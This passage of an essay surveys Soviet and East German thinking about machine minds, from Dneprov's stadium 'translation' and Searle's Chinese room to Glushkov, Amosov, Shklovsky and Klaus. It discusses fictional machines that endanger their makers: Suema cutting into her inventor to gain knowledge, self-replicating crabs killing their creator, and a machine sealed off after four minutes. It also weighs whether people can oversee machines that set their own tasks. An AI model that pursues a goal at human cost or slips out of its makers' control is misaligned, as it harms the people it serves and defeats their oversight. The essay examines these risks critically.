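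This goes on for about four hours in great heat. The narrator handles some 75 numbers, and a student from Saratov feels dizzy and leaves. The next day Zarubin asks who knows what they did, and nobody does. When he asks who knows Portuguese, everybody laughs. He then reads out a Portuguese sentence and the Russian translation that the delegates had produced in the stadium by acting as the parts of the Ural, a Soviet computer. The Georgians held the program, the Ukrainians the grammar and the Russians the dictionary. The translation says that people achieve the greatest goals through small but continuous "ekkedt". The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator thinks at once of the student from Saratov.

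Zarubin argues that translating takes no thought, because the delegates did everything the computer does when it translates and none of them knew what the task was. If people did not have the sentence in mind while they served as the machine's parts, he says, it makes no sense to look for thoughts in radio tubes and magnetic cores, which nobody believes can think. The audience roars its agreement.

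One delegate, Anton Golovin, objects that the delegates acted like single neurons, and nobody claims that a single neuron has thoughts. Before the lecture he had argued, much as Turing did, that we only politely agree that other people think. Golovin sits down after Zarubin answers that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to the people producing them. Zarubin also mentions Hegel, repeating the old charge of idealism.

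Golovin gave up his objection too soon. The delegates in the stadium together produced a translation without any of them knowing it, but their ignorance does not show that the whole they formed cannot think. Otherwise the same argument would prove that a Lisbon schoolteacher does not understand Portuguese, since none of her nerve cells does. Golovin's objection shows only that Zarubin's experiment cannot decide the question, not that the stadium understood anything.

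Zarubin ends by calling thinking "a higher form of motion of living matter". This definition excludes a computer made of tubes, but his own computer consisted of 1,400 living people. He also misreports Turing as holding that one must become a machine to find out whether machines think. Turing described that view as the extreme form of an objection to thinking machines and rejected it because it leads to solipsism.

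The nonsense word "ekkedt" doesn't clearly help Zarubin's case. A human translator would have noticed that it is not a word, but a brain also produces nonsense when it loses some of its parts.

### What Searle's Chinese room adds

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment very similar to the one in "The Game". Philosophers in Moscow noticed the likeness decades later, when one of them remembered the story's plot but not its author, whom a reader identified. The philosophy news site Daily Nous then asked whether Dneprov had come up with the idea two decades before Searle. Nothing suggests that Searle knew the story.

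Searle imagines himself locked in a room with stacks of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese signs to hand out in reply to the signs that come in, and he recognises the signs only by their shapes. People outside take the incoming signs as questions about a story and his replies as answers, which are as good as a native speaker's. By following the rules he has run a program, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

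As in the stadium, people who can think carry out a program without understanding what it is about. Neither author appeals to a soul. Searle held that the brain is a machine that thinks, and that a machine made of another material could think only if it had the brain's power to cause thought. Unlike Zarubin, who required "living matter", Searle left open the possibility that other materials could think.

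Searle made the argument stronger. He compares the Chinese questions with questions in English, which he answers because he understands them. The delegates had no such comparison, and Zarubin could have removed some of their ignorance simply by telling them the purpose of the game. Searle's room also does much more than the stadium. A device that looked up one sentence in a dictionary would hardly have passed Kolmogorov's test of an intelligent conversation, so Zarubin's experiment does not count against Kolmogorov's view. A room that answers like a native speaker comes close to passing, and Searle denies that passing would be enough to show understanding.

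Golovin's objection also applies to the Chinese room, where philosophers call it the systems reply. It holds that the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle had a better answer than Zarubin's joke. He supposes that the man memorizes the rules, does the work in his head and leaves the room. The man then contains the whole system, and he still does not understand Chinese.

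Zarubin could have done the same with one delegate. If each of the 1,400 handled about 75 numbers, the translation took some 105,000 small steps. One person who spent ten seconds on each would need about twelve days without sleep. She would have done the work of the entire computer and would know no more Portuguese than before.

A defender of the system can still say that her ignorance is evidence only about her. In Searle's case, the man says no when someone asks him in English whether he knows Chinese, but when someone asks in Chinese, the reply that comes out is a fluent yes. Searle needs a reason to believe the first answer and dismiss the second, and he argues that rules about the shapes of signs can never supply their meaning. That is a serious claim, but the thought experiment assumes it more than it proves it. Treating the man's answer as the whole system's answer repeats Zarubin's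 mistake, though much less obviously.

MDWiki's article *Anatoly Dneprov (writer)* also connects the stadium with the "China brain", which the American philosopher Ned Block described in 1978. Block imagined the population of China, linked by radio, reproducing the organisation of one person's brain. His example addresses Golovin's point directly, because the people copy a brain instead of a translation program. Block doubted that such a nation would feel anything.

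Kirtchik treats "The Game" as an early statement of the view that prevailed in the Soviet Union, that a computer helps people think but does not think itself. She quotes Zarubin's conclusion as Dneprov's own. She may be right, but Dneprov has Golovin make the best objection to it, and the hero of a story he wrote in 1958 argues the opposite at length.

### The official answer to the dangerous machine

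The view of computers as tools could also reassure people who feared them. Marx had argued in the first volume of *Capital* that machinery brought workers misery because of how capitalists used it, not because of the machinery itself. A loom could shorten or lengthen the working day, depending on who owned it. Soviet writers applied this argument to computers. They reasoned that a machine has no aims and serves its owner, so it threatens people only if its owner gains from harming them. In their view, capitalists gained from unemployment and war, but a people that owned its machines would not.

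People who agreed on little else accepted this conclusion. Materialist used it in 1953 to condemn cybernetics, defenders of cybernetics used it in 1955 to excuse Wiener's warnings, and Kolman was still using it against Wiener in the 1960s. In East Germany, the philosopher Hermann Ley devoted a book to the fear of technology.

The answer is persuasive about jobs, because who owns a machine that does the work of a hundred people strongly affects whether those people get more leisure or lose their wages. It is less persuasive about war, since the Soviet state had used its first Strela computers for work on the hydrogen bomb. Its main weakness is that it rests on the premise that a machine serves its owner, so it does not cover the dangers of a machine its owner cannot control.

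Ivan Yefremov, the novelist whose two-eyed aliens Kolmogorov had mocked, extended the same optimism to meetings between civilizations in "The Heart of the Serpent". Astronauts from a communist Earth meet grey-skinned beings who breathe fluorine, and the two crews part as friends. Yefremov wrote the story as a rebuttal to "First Contact", a 1945 story by the American Murray Leinster, in which two crews distrust each other until they find a solution in shrewd business practice. In his introduction to the American translation, published in *More Soviet Science Fiction* (Yefremov, Dnieprov and colleagues), Isaac Asimov summarized Yefremov's premise as the belief that communist society will set man's goodness free, and that this cannot happen under capitalism. If good character comes from a good society, there is no reason to extend the same trust to a machine that has never lived in one.

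### "Suema"

The name of Dneprov's machine, spelled "Siema" in the translation, stands for "self-improving electronic machine". Its inventor tells the story to a writer on a night train. The inventor had missed his own train because he sat down at a station to prove to himself that the machine was wrong.

The inventor begins by arguing that a machine can deal in meanings. The English word "elephant" is twice as long as the Russian *slon*, but both bring the same animal to mind, and a string of noughts and ones could too. A man who touches hot iron pulls back his hand, and he does the same if somebody shouts "hot". If he had learned "nought" as the word for hot, he would pull back at "nought". This is a clever use of Pavlov's second signal system, or speech, which Materialist had cited to argue that machines have nothing in common with us. The inventor replies that speech is a code and that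 computers handle codes.

His example has a gap, though. The shout works because the man knows that hot iron burns. A machine that had only read the word would have the code but no experience of burns.

The inventor got the idea for his design from an illness. After a wartime concussion his memory began to fail. One day he could not find the word "pencil", so he asked his assistant for "the thing you write with", and she brought a pen. A neurologist compared the nervous system to a radio installation with damaged wires and lent him Pavlov's lectures. The inventor's brain had kept working with a word missing, as the stadium did after the student from Saratov left, which gives some support to Golovin's view.

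Suema stores what she reads as magnetic dots on the inside of a glass sphere one metre across. She keeps only what is new to her, has tens of thousands of spare circuits for growth, and gives only answers that pass a logic check. She soon knows nearly all the European languages and a good deal of medicine, and argues with her maker. When she tells him not to talk nonsense and he tells her not to be rude, she replies that he is the rude one, because he addresses her familiarly although she is a lady and they have not been introduced. When he asks what she means by "understand", she says that she understands whatever is in her memory and does not contradict the laws of logic known to her.

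Later Suema comes at her inventor with a scalpel to study his higher nervous system. She bears him no malice, but he built her to add to her knowledge, his brain holds knowledge she lacks, and the laws of logic don't forbid cutting it open. Kolman held that every purpose of a machine comes from its designers, and Suema's does, yet it still endangers the man who gave it to her. Dneprov thus imagined the danger of a badly chosen purpose in 1958, two years before Wiener warned of it in *Science*.

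The inventor of the machine Suema in Dneprov's story is a Soviet engineer who lives on his pension and a little translating. He has nobody to exploit, so ownership does not explain why the machine goes wrong. Asimov noticed that the story repeats the Frankenstein plot without its usual moral, since the designer only has to improve the design. The narrator looks forward to the next model with the word "Splendid!" This attitude is reasonable when a machine's failure leaves its maker able to try again. It is less useful for a machine as clever as Suema but much stronger, because its maker might not survive the first failure.

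### "Crabs on the Island"

Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* first appeared in a 1959 Russian anthology, according to a 2021 Schlock Value review, and was published in an English magazine in 1968. An engineer named Cookling and the narrator, Bud, land on an uninhabited island less than two miles across, where a ship will fetch them in twenty days. They spend three days wheeling ingots of iron, copper and zinc to marked places, leaving some heaps with all the metals, some with only one, and a few buried. The last crate holds a metal crab that weighs at most ten pounds and has a mirror on its back to catch the sun. When Bud's shadow falls on it, it walks back into the light. Cookling says they have come to test Darwin's theory.

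The crab builds copies of itself out of the ingots. When Bud demands to know where the second one came from, Cookling chortles that it was "born during the night" (reprinted in Larque Press, 2018). If every crab makes one copy a day, there are 1,024 after ten days, weighing about four and a half tonnes in total, and more than a million after twenty. Seven crates of metal would not last long at that rate. The copies differ slightly from one another, and when the ingots run out, the crabs begin to take each other apart. The winners make more crabs.

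Cookling wants a weapon that would breed on enemy territory and eat the enemy's metal, and he expects the struggle among the crabs to perfect it without further work by engineers. But the crabs that survive are those good at getting metal on this island, whether or not they suit the Admiralty. In the end a crab kills Cookling for the metal in his false teeth.

Andryushchenko's solar-powered creatures had nothing at stake because they could wait in the dark forever, whereas on Dneprov's island the other crabs use any crab that waits as raw material. The crabs also fit Kolmogorov's later idea of purposes that nobody set, but Dneprov's story includes the danger that Kolmogorov left out.

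A Soviet editor could read the tale as a satire on Western militarism. Cookling is a fat, sweating liar who pays the sailors from a wad of notes, and his employers want the crabs for war. They are partly to blame, since nobody would breed such machines without an enemy in mind. But the crabs would multiply and compete for scarce metal in the same way under a Soviet admiral, and they would attack him too if he had metal teeth like Cookling's.

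Dneprov made self-replication look too easy. His crab needs only sunlight, water and clean metal, but a real machine that copied itself would need all the materials in its electronics. Most random changes to a complicated mechanism also break it, and twenty days at one generation a day is little time for natural selection. The story exaggerates how fast machines could evolve, but it explains well why people who leave the design to selection also give up control over the result.

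### The machine in "Far Rainbow"

Arkady Strugatsky, an expert in Japanese, and his brother Boris, an astronomer, published the short novel "Far Rainbow" in 1963. It takes place in a communist future, on a planet given over to physicists. The spaceship captain Leonid Gorbovsky mentions the Massachusetts machine, a cybernetic device of enormous speed and memory. After it had run for four minutes, its makers switched it off, cut its power supply, cemented up its entrances, mined the site and put barbed wire round it.

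Somebody asks what was wrong with the machine, and Gorbovsky says that it had begun to behave. He doesn't understand this himself. When he asked one of its makers, the maker would say only that it had been frightening. A listener finds the subject uninteresting, but Gorbovsky is not so sure. The ruling Council has forbidden anyone to turn the machine on again, and he points out that the Council can lift its own ban.

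The brothers never say what the machine did, so the episode is no evidence that such a device is possible. It is interesting for how the makers react. Dneprov's inventor knows what went wrong with Suema and can plan a better one, but the makers of the Massachusetts machine know so little about theirs that cement and mines seem to them the only safe course. They barely managed to stop it after four minutes, which fits Wiener's earlier warning that a machine may act faster than people can check it.

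The machine stands in Massachusetts, which may have made the passage easier to print. Asimov had reasoned that the riskiest science fiction for a Soviet author was a warning about where society was heading. But Gorbovsky has talked to one of the machine's makers, so they live in his own time, when Earth is communist and nobody profits from unemployment or war.

The main plot makes the same point without a thinking machine. The physicists' experiments release a wave that destroys everything living on the planet, and the one large ship within reach has room only for the children. Everybody on Rainbow works for the common good, and the physicists were only trying to find a way to move people instantly through space.

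## Glushkov, Amosov and Shklovsky on machines that exceed their makers, 1962–1982

The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov wanted machines that would outdo their builders at planning, design and mathematics, and he thought people could keep control of them. He ran the computing centre of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences in Kiev, which became the Institute of Cybernetics in February 1962. He had come to computers from algebra and knew more philosophy than most engineers. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi (2022), in *Evolution of Philosophical and Socio-Economic Views of Academician Victor Glushkov*, quote his recollection of reading Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* in the eighth class at school and not resting until he understood every term. He believed that philosophy later kept him from a common mistake of the late 1950s, forecasting that machines would translate better than professionals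 within five years.

### Thinking as the transformation of information

In *Cybernetics, a Powerful Factor in Scientific Technical Progress*, the translation of a 1962 article, Glushkov (1963) explained why he expected so much of computers. He argued that any information, whether a sentence, sunlight or the noise of a waterfall, can be written in a uniform way, for instance as numbers. Any rules for processing it, however complicated, are combinations of a small number of elementary rules, and a universal computer can carry out all of these in any order. Glushkov held that all human intellectual activity ultimately consists of transforming information, so to automate a piece of it, people have to find its rules and write them as a program.

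In a report on Soviet artificial intelligence, the CIA (1964) summarised a fuller version of Glushkov's argument. He now described a thinking system as one that turns words in some standard alphabet into other words. Some of its rules may involve chance, and others may change the rules themselves over time in response to the environment. Glushkov said that because a digital computer can follow all these kinds of rules, it can theoretically model any thought process "on the informational level".

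Pavlov's dog is an easy example. Suppose the system starts with a rule that turns the word "food" into the word "saliva". It also has a rule for adding rules. If a word has often arrived together with "food", the system adds a rule that turns that word into "saliva" too. Once "bell" has arrived with "food" often enough, the system has a rule that turns "bell" into "saliva", although no programmer wrote it.

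The claim about computers is sound, provided the machine has enough memory and somebody can state the rules. A critic would deny that all intellectual activity is the transformation of information, which Glushkov asserted more than he argued for. The phrase "on the informational level" makes the claim easier to accept by limiting it to a person's inputs and outputs, leaving open whether the model would feel anything.

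Glushkov also accepted that the brain might follow infinitely many rules, but he expected that a model with enough of the essential ones would behave like a brain. He may have been right, but people often don't discover that a rule is essential until it is missing. A chess program can lack the rule for castling and still play almost normally, but without the rule about check it is useless.

### Does a machine do only what people tell it to?

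In June 1962 about a thousand specialists met in Moscow to discuss the philosophical problems of cybernetics. The neurophysiologist Pyotr Anokhin argued that a machine can solve only the problems people assign to it, by methods people have put into it. Glushkov and the automation specialist Alexander Feldbaum replied that some machines already posed and solved a series of smaller problems by themselves while solving a complicated one.

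This answers only part of the objection, because a person chose the larger problem that the smaller ones serve. Anokhin's point about methods was easier to challenge, because Soviet laboratories had begun to build machines whose methods came partly from experience. CIA analysts described one such experiment, on recognising handwritten digits, by Mark Aizerman at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow.

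Measuring sixty features of a written digit, for example, gives a point in a space of sixty dimensions. Aizerman's colleague Emmanuil Braverman supposed that written 3s would lie close together in such a space, and written 5s close together somewhere else. He called this the compactness hypothesis. In one of Aizerman's methods, each sample digit raises a hill around its point, highest at the point and falling away with distance. When a new digit arrives, the machine compares the combined height of the hills raised at its point by the 0s, by the 1s, and so on, and chooses the digit with the highest.

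The machine trained on ten samples each of five digits and made no mistakes when tested on 150 of each. With all ten digits and 140 tests of each, it was right 85 per cent of the time. People had set the task and labelled the samples, so Anokhin was still right about who assigns the problem, but the machine derived its criterion for telling the digits apart from the samples. In the 1990s, Western researchers built one of the most successful learning techniques of the time on Aizerman's idea.

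### What the laboratories could do in 1964

Most of the other results the CIA collected were narrower. A machine in Kiev, built under V. A. Kovalevsky, read 35,000 typewritten digits, some of them only half printed, and failed on two. It compared each digit with stored standard images, shifted and altered in every permitted way, a method that works well for typewritten digits but much less well for handwriting. Surgeons in Moscow had a program that learned from case histories to predict outcomes for burn patients, and most of its predictions were correct. Work on planning and on machines that form a general picture of their surroundings had hardly begun, although the CIA's analysts thought the West was no further along.

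American interest in Soviet computing went back at least to the summer of 1960, when the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum visited Soviet institutes and wrote up what he saw. In 1964, American analysts concluded that Soviet research on artificial intelligence was about level with American research and would advance at least as fast as work in the West. But they relied mainly on published Soviet papers, and for some meetings they had only the titles. Published papers are better evidence of what theorists were thinking about than of what factories could build, and the analysts wrote only that Soviet engineers would "probably" be able to turn the theories into equipment.

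Observers in Washington were also struck by how freely Soviet scientists discussed whether machines could think, and judged that Kolmogorov's functional view was becoming dominant. They cited Glushkov and three authors from Kazan, Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in, as evidence. Aksel Berg had flatly rejected the functional view in 1962, so it was probably less dominant than they thought.

### Why people needed machines better than themselves

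According to the CIA, many Soviet researchers, unlike their American colleagues, believed that slow evolution had brought the human brain to certain limits of memory and speed. A perfect copy would therefore do no better than the brain at the same tasks. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, said that engineers should copy nature creatively instead of literally to get better results than nature had. *Kommunist*, the party's theoretical journal, wrote that industrial processes were already exceeding people's ability to control them and that machines would have to take over even mental work in such cases.

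In 1962 Glushkov wrote that, according to preliminary figures, the whole adult population of the Soviet Union would be working in planning, accounting and management by 1980 if the state met the economy's growing complexity only by hiring more administrators. He wanted a national computer network to do this work instead.

One of his practical examples was railway design, which requires weighing the cost of digging against the cost of running trains up steeper slopes. Experienced engineers took many months to plan a thousand kilometres of line and could compare only some of the possible routes. The computer "Kiev" took two hours, and its routes were on average ten per cent cheaper. On a thousand kilometres this saved ten million roubles, more than the state had spent on the computing centre since it opened.

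In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, recorded in hospital in January 1982, Glushkov also described a steelmaking contest between the best operators and operators advised by a computer. A melt took 12 to 14 minutes, but analysing its carbon content took 30 to 40, so operators had to judge by experience when to stop the blast of air. Glushkov proposed to plant directors that their best operators run production for three days, and that any operator run it for another three with the computer's advice. By his account, the advised operators did better at every plant, and steel output rose by 10 to 12 per cent. He had an interest in the result and was recalling it twenty years later, but the claim is plausible because a computer that takes continual readings has an advantage in such a short process.

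Glushkov explained that operators still turned the knobs because no director would hand an expensive converter to a machine he could not understand. If the steel froze inside, somebody would have to answer for it. Glushkov kept a person in charge for reasons of responsibility and psychology, and he does not appear to have thought the machine incapable of doing the whole job.

### Cleverer than a person, but not than humanity

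At the 1962 conference Glushkov said that a machine could be "smarter" than one person or even a group of people, but not than human society as a whole. He reasoned that since people had made machines for their own use, people would always have the more important part in thought and knowledge. This does not follow, because having made machines does not guarantee that people will always contribute more.

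Glushkov soon gave a different reason in "Thinking and Cybernetics". He argued that machines cannot become cleverer than humanity because the idea of collective human reason must always include what people have created to strengthen it. Articles with this title appeared in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1963 and in the government newspaper *Izvestiya* on 4 July of that year, and a 32-page pamphlet followed in 1966. The text that Pikhorovych and Samarskyi quote for this argument fills only four pages of a 2003 reprint, so it is probably the newspaper version.

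This is true, but only by definition, because it compares machines with people and machines together, and a part cannot outdo a whole that contains it. People were worried about how machines would compare with humans on their own. A chess player who loses to a computer has still been outplayed by it, even though the two together could not have been weaker than the computer alone.

Glushkov's other, more substantial claim in the same text was that machines will be no more than tools by which people increase their power over nature, as long as human society exists. He thought it quite conceivable that machines would set tasks for themselves and for each other, but people would always decide the most general tasks, such as how to transform nature and develop society. He was making a claim about control, and he allowed machines a great deal of initiative below the top level.

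Glushkov's own forecast about administrators is the best argument against his position. He wanted the machines because people could no longer take in all the information that planning required, but those same people would be badly placed to check what the machines had done with it. A government might still choose general goals while depending on machines to work out which goals were possible and whether it had reached them. Glushkov could answer that ministers already depend on their officials in this way, and officials can mislead them. But if machines set tasks for one another, there might be nobody below the minister who understood the whole chain.

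Pikhorovych and Samarskyi praise Glushkov for siding neither with enthusiasts who expected machines to do everything nor with pessimists who frightened people with a revolt of the robots. By 1971 he had turned the division of labour between humans and machines into a slogan, in a *Literaturnaya gazeta* article whose title means "To man what is human, to the machine what is the machine's".

### Amosov's model of the mind

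Glushkov's theory compared minds and machines by their inputs and outputs. Nikolai Amosov, a heart surgeon in Kiev, wanted a model that also had something like attention and feelings inside. He was already a client of Glushkov's workshops, which built him a heart-lung machine that Glushkov remembered as the first used in heart operations in the Soviet Union. In 1962 Amosov ran a seminar at the Ukrainian Academy on topics from the coding of nerve signals to human thinking. His department then joined Glushkov's institute, and in 1965 he published *Modelling of Thinking and the Mind*.

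Nodes in Amosov's network stood for whole ideas, such as food, danger or running away, rather than single nerve cells, and passed excitation to the nodes connected with them. A separate mechanism found the most excited node at each moment, strengthened it and damped all the others, so that the system attended to one thing at a time. Other nodes stood for needs and feelings. For example, if the sight of food gives "eat" a strength of 5 and a strange noise gives "run" a strength of 4, the system eats. If fear then adds 2 to "run", it leaves the food and runs, even though the food and the noise have not changed.

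Andryushchenko had objected in 1960 that a machine has no needs. Amosov's network has a number called "hunger" that functions partly like a need, because it changes what the system does. Whether "hunger" is the right name depends on what happens if the system ignores the number. In a simulation, nothing happens unless the programmer has provided for it. A robot, however, stops when it runs out of power, and in the 1970s Amosov's group built a wheeled robot, TAIR, that a network of this kind steered around obstacles.

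The design was limited as a way of exceeding its makers because people chose the nodes. The system could combine ideas that Amosov's group had thought of, but it could not easily arrive at others. Aizerman's digit reader was a much simpler device, but it found a criterion that its builders had not written down.

### Recorded minds and artificial successors

Glushkov also proposed what he called informational immortality, which Pikhorovych and Samarskyi report without a date. A computer would record a person's consciousness, which would keep working after the person died. Some of Kolmogorov's critics could not bear the thought of turning a person into code, but Glushkov presented it as a benefit.

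The idea follows from his theory. If a mind is a system of rules for transforming information, then anything that follows the same rules has the same mind, at least on the informational level. The rules would be extremely hard to discover, since most of what a person would say in situations that never arise leaves no trace in behaviour. Identity is also a problem, because the recording could start running while the person was still alive. There would then be two of them, and it would be strange to tell the one in the hospital bed that he was going to survive. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi call the idea naive because it treats consciousness as the function of a single brain.

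The proposal is also hard to reconcile with what Glushkov wrote in 1963. A computer running a recorded person would be more than a tool, since it would have a person's wishes and presumably a person's claims on others. Society would then include machines as members, and the assurance that people will always set the general tasks would no longer rule out machines setting them.

The astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky had already gone further in *Universe, Life, Mind*, a popular 1962 book about life on other worlds. He suggested that natural intelligent beings might be only a stage on the way to artificial ones. He expected that sciences such as cybernetics would sooner or later allow a civilisation to make thinking beings more capable than itself. Such beings, he thought, could improve themselves and live far longer than organisms, which would suit them to journeys between the stars.

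The argument affects what people searching the sky should expect to find. Suppose a civilisation takes a thousand years to get from its first radio transmitter to artificial successors, which then last a million years. An observer who came upon it at a random moment in that history would meet the artificial beings about 999 times in 1,000. The result depends entirely on the two assumed durations, and there is no evidence for either. If the successors usually destroyed themselves within a century, or nobody ever managed to build them, the observer would nearly always meet the original inhabitants. In 1976 Shklovsky himself argued in *Voprosy filosofii* that humanity might be the only civilisation in the galaxy or even beyond it.

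Glushkov had promised that machines would remain tools for as long as human society exists. Shklovsky considered what might exist afterwards, and treated the change from natural to artificial beings as progress. He said little about how the natural beings would disappear.

### Theorem proving and the evidence algorithm

Glushkov chose mathematical proof as his test of whether machines could do creative work. He knew the field from his own work on Hilbert's fifth problem, a famous question about continuous groups, on which he published a paper in 1959. In the 1962 article he listed proving new theorems among the future uses of computers. He wrote that such work was only now beginning, and hoped computers would before long help develop the very foundations of mathematics and the natural sciences. That year his Kiev seminar on automating thought covered theorem proving, games, pattern recognition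 and musical composition. He returned to logic and automation in *Introduction to Cybernetics*, the book Kraft later reviewed, published in Kiev in 1964 and in English in 1966.

In principle a machine can find a proof without any insight. In the standard system of logic, a program that lists every possible derivation, shortest first, must eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one. But there can be too many derivations to search in practice. If ten moves are possible at each step and the proof takes twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try, and a machine that tried a million a second would need about three million years.

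In about 1970 Glushkov proposed a way round this, known in English as the "evidence algorithm", though the Russian word translated as "evidence" means obviousness. When mathematicians write a proof, they leave out steps that a competent reader can fill in. Glushkov wanted a formal language close to ordinary mathematical writing, in which a person would set out the main steps. The machine would try to fill each gap and accept the step as obvious if it succeeded. It would also have a library of definitions and earlier theorems, and would accept more steps as obvious as the library grew and its search methods improved.

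If a mathematician divides the proof in the example above into five parts of four steps each, the machine has to search 10,000 sequences for each part, or 50,000 in all, which takes a twentieth of a second. Progress would be slow because a machine has to search 10,000 times as many sequences to bridge a gap of eight steps instead of four. As with Kolmogorov's switches, speed alone would hardly help, and most of the improvement had to come from the library and from knowing which moves to ignore.

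The scheme gave the machine the routine part of a proof and, at least at first, left the idea to a person. Glushkov liked to organise research this way, and held that a long programme was worth starting only if each stage was useful by itself. In the recordings of January 1982, he counted the small computers MIR-1 and MIR-2 as early stages of a programme to make machines more intelligent, and said that a machine for automating proofs was in prospect. He died later that month.

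### What machines had proved by October 2026

The forecast of 1962 came true much later than "not too distant" suggests. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced its hardest tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems and had then solved the only problem no AI system had solved before. The problem writers already know the answers, so the problems test skill rather than discovery.

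OpenAI went further on 6 October 2026 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, releasing 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that they include a result on where the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, cannot be zero. Another manuscript offers a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step against the rules of logic. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal version may contain errors.

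In the checked manuscripts, the work is divided somewhat as Glushkov wanted, with a text for people to read and a machine that verifies the steps, but a machine now writes the text as well. Modern systems became able to do this by training on text and practising on problems, not by gradually widening what counts as obvious. Practice gives them a sense of which moves are worth trying, and the search of 1970 was so slow because it had too little of that sense.

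Glushkov reserved the choice of the most general tasks for people, and the evidence from mathematics does not yet contradict him. Riemann published his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859, and Hodge posed his conjecture in the mid-twentieth century. The proof assistant Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the definitions in a file, but someone still has to read those definitions and decide whether they match what Hodge meant.

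## Georg Klaus and cybernetic philosophy in East Germany, 1952–1971

Glushkov expected people to keep choosing the most general tasks even if machines took over the lower-level ones. In East Germany, the ruling Socialist Unity Party chose the most general tasks. Its leaders first rejected cybernetics, then adopted it as an aid to government, and finally decided that it threatened their authority. In *Kybernetik in der DDR*, the historian Jérôme Segal (2001) divides this history into three phases: resistance until 1961, official adoption from 1961 to 1963, then overreach and retreat until 1971. He worked from archives and interviews, and he warns that the former cyberneticians he met in the 1990s all tended to present themselves as victims.

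### From a translated attack to the party's own journal

Mikhail Yaroshevsky's attack on cybernetics as a science of obscurantists appeared in Moscow in April 1952 and in the East German magazine *Neue Welt* a month later. Arnošt Kolman's defence of cybernetics followed in 1955 as a supplement to the magazine *Forum*. In 1956 the journal *Sowjetwissenschaft* (Soviet Science) printed Materialist's 1953 attack on cybernetics, followed directly by Kolman's defence.

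The philosopher Georg Klaus had arranged for *Forum* to publish Kolman, although he knew no Russian. Klaus was a railwayman's son from Nuremberg and had studied mathematics for three semesters when the Nazis arrested him in 1933 as a communist organiser. He spent years in prison and in the Dachau concentration camp, where he played chess without a board to keep his mind in order. In 1953 he became professor of logic and epistemology at the Humboldt University in Berlin. Formal logic had also been under suspicion as a bourgeois science, so he had some experience defending a discipline against that charge.

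In 1957 Klaus gave a lecture called "Electronic Brain Against Human Brain?", in which he opposed both those who reduced cybernetics to crude mechanism and those who rejected it in the name of dialectics. A year later he wrote for *Einheit* (Unity), the journal of the party's Central Committee. Segal shows that Klaus built the article carefully, spending seven pages on Marx and the Soviet Union before asking whether machines can think. Klaus noted that the American ENIAC did 250 multiplications a second, the Swedish BESK 3,000 and the Moscow BESM 8,000, and that there would have been no Sputnik without computers. These facts made cybernetics look like a field in which the Soviet Union was ahead, though they had no bearing on whether machines can think, and even Materialist had admired fast calculators.

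### Cybernetics as a confirmation of Marxism

Klaus's main work on cybernetics, *Cybernetics in Philosophical Perspective*, came out in August 1961. Kolman had argued that a Marxist could accept cybernetics, but Klaus went further and claimed that it confirmed dialectical materialism. In his account, a control loop corresponded to a dialectical unity of opposites, feedback to the dialectical relation of cause and effect, and information to the relation between matter and consciousness.

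Klaus's favourite example was Marx's account of prices, which he drew as a loop like a thermostat's. When the price of a commodity rises above its value, capital flows into the trade, production grows and the price falls; the reverse happens when the price sinks below the value. Segal (2009), in *Programmer un pays*, quotes Klaus's conclusion of 1960 that, to put it in an extreme form, Marx was "the first cybernetician". Ferdinand Lassalle, a socialist rival of Marx, had held that wages can never rise for long because better-paid workers have more children and the extra workers push wages down again. Klaus used another diagram against this argument and called the loop a bad feedback.

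Klaus's price diagram is accurate, but it does not confirm Marx, because it redraws a process that Marx had already described. Feedback diagrams could also represent non-Marxist economics, and *Scientific American* had published one of John Maynard Keynes's economics in 1952. Klaus admitted something like this in 1970, when he wrote that the foundations of such a scheme come from political economy and have nothing to do with cybernetics.

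Klaus had a better answer to Wiener's remark that information is neither matter nor energy. According to *Red Helmsman* (Baker 2011), a study of East German cybernetics, he called information a property of properties, not a third realm of being alongside matter and mind. A printed page, for example, has the property of being dark in some places and light in others, and the information lies in how those places are arranged. An arrangement requires something to arrange, so information always needs a material carrier, and the charge of idealism fails.

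This answer is neat, but it does not resolve the harder part of the old complaint, because the same arrangement can still recur in a wire or a nerve.

Klaus knew that he was adding to Marxist doctrine. In a 1964 reply to the physicist Max Steenbeck, he said that the classic Marxist writers were not Church Fathers whose theses hold for all time, and that they had said nothing about cybernetics, mathematical logic or quantum physics. Franz (2013), a memoir and study by one of Klaus's students, takes its title, *»Die marxistischen Klassiker sind keine Kirchenväter«*, from this reply. Klaus added that philosophers should think instead of hunting for quotations, although his own 1961 book contains a great many of them.

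### What Klaus thought a machine could do

In October 1960 Klaus published an article on control loops and organisms in *Neues Deutschland*, the party's daily newspaper. One section was headed "Confirmation of dialectical materialism", and another argued that robots cannot think dialectically. The two claims are compatible, since a boiler with a thermostat may be an example of dialectics without understanding dialectics. But the second claim also reserved a role for philosophers. According to Segal, the position was that cybernetics serves philosophy and cannot replace it.

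Elsewhere Klaus credited machines with far more. He took his account of thinking from the West German engineer Karl Steinbuch, and according to Franz, finding Steinbuch's definition was a moment of discovery for him. Steinbuch held that some systems contain an internal model of the outside world. Before acting, such a system tries several possible actions on the model, predicts how the world would probably react, and carries out only the one that brings the desired reaction. It learns by correcting the model after successes and failures.

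Klaus regarded building an inner model as the highest way in which any cybernetic system deals with its surroundings. A prisoner playing chess without a board uses such a model when he tries a move in his head, imagines the reply, dislikes it and tries another. A chess program does the same with numbers. Klaus found inner models in human brains and in other organisms, and he expected to find them in "thinking machines" as well.

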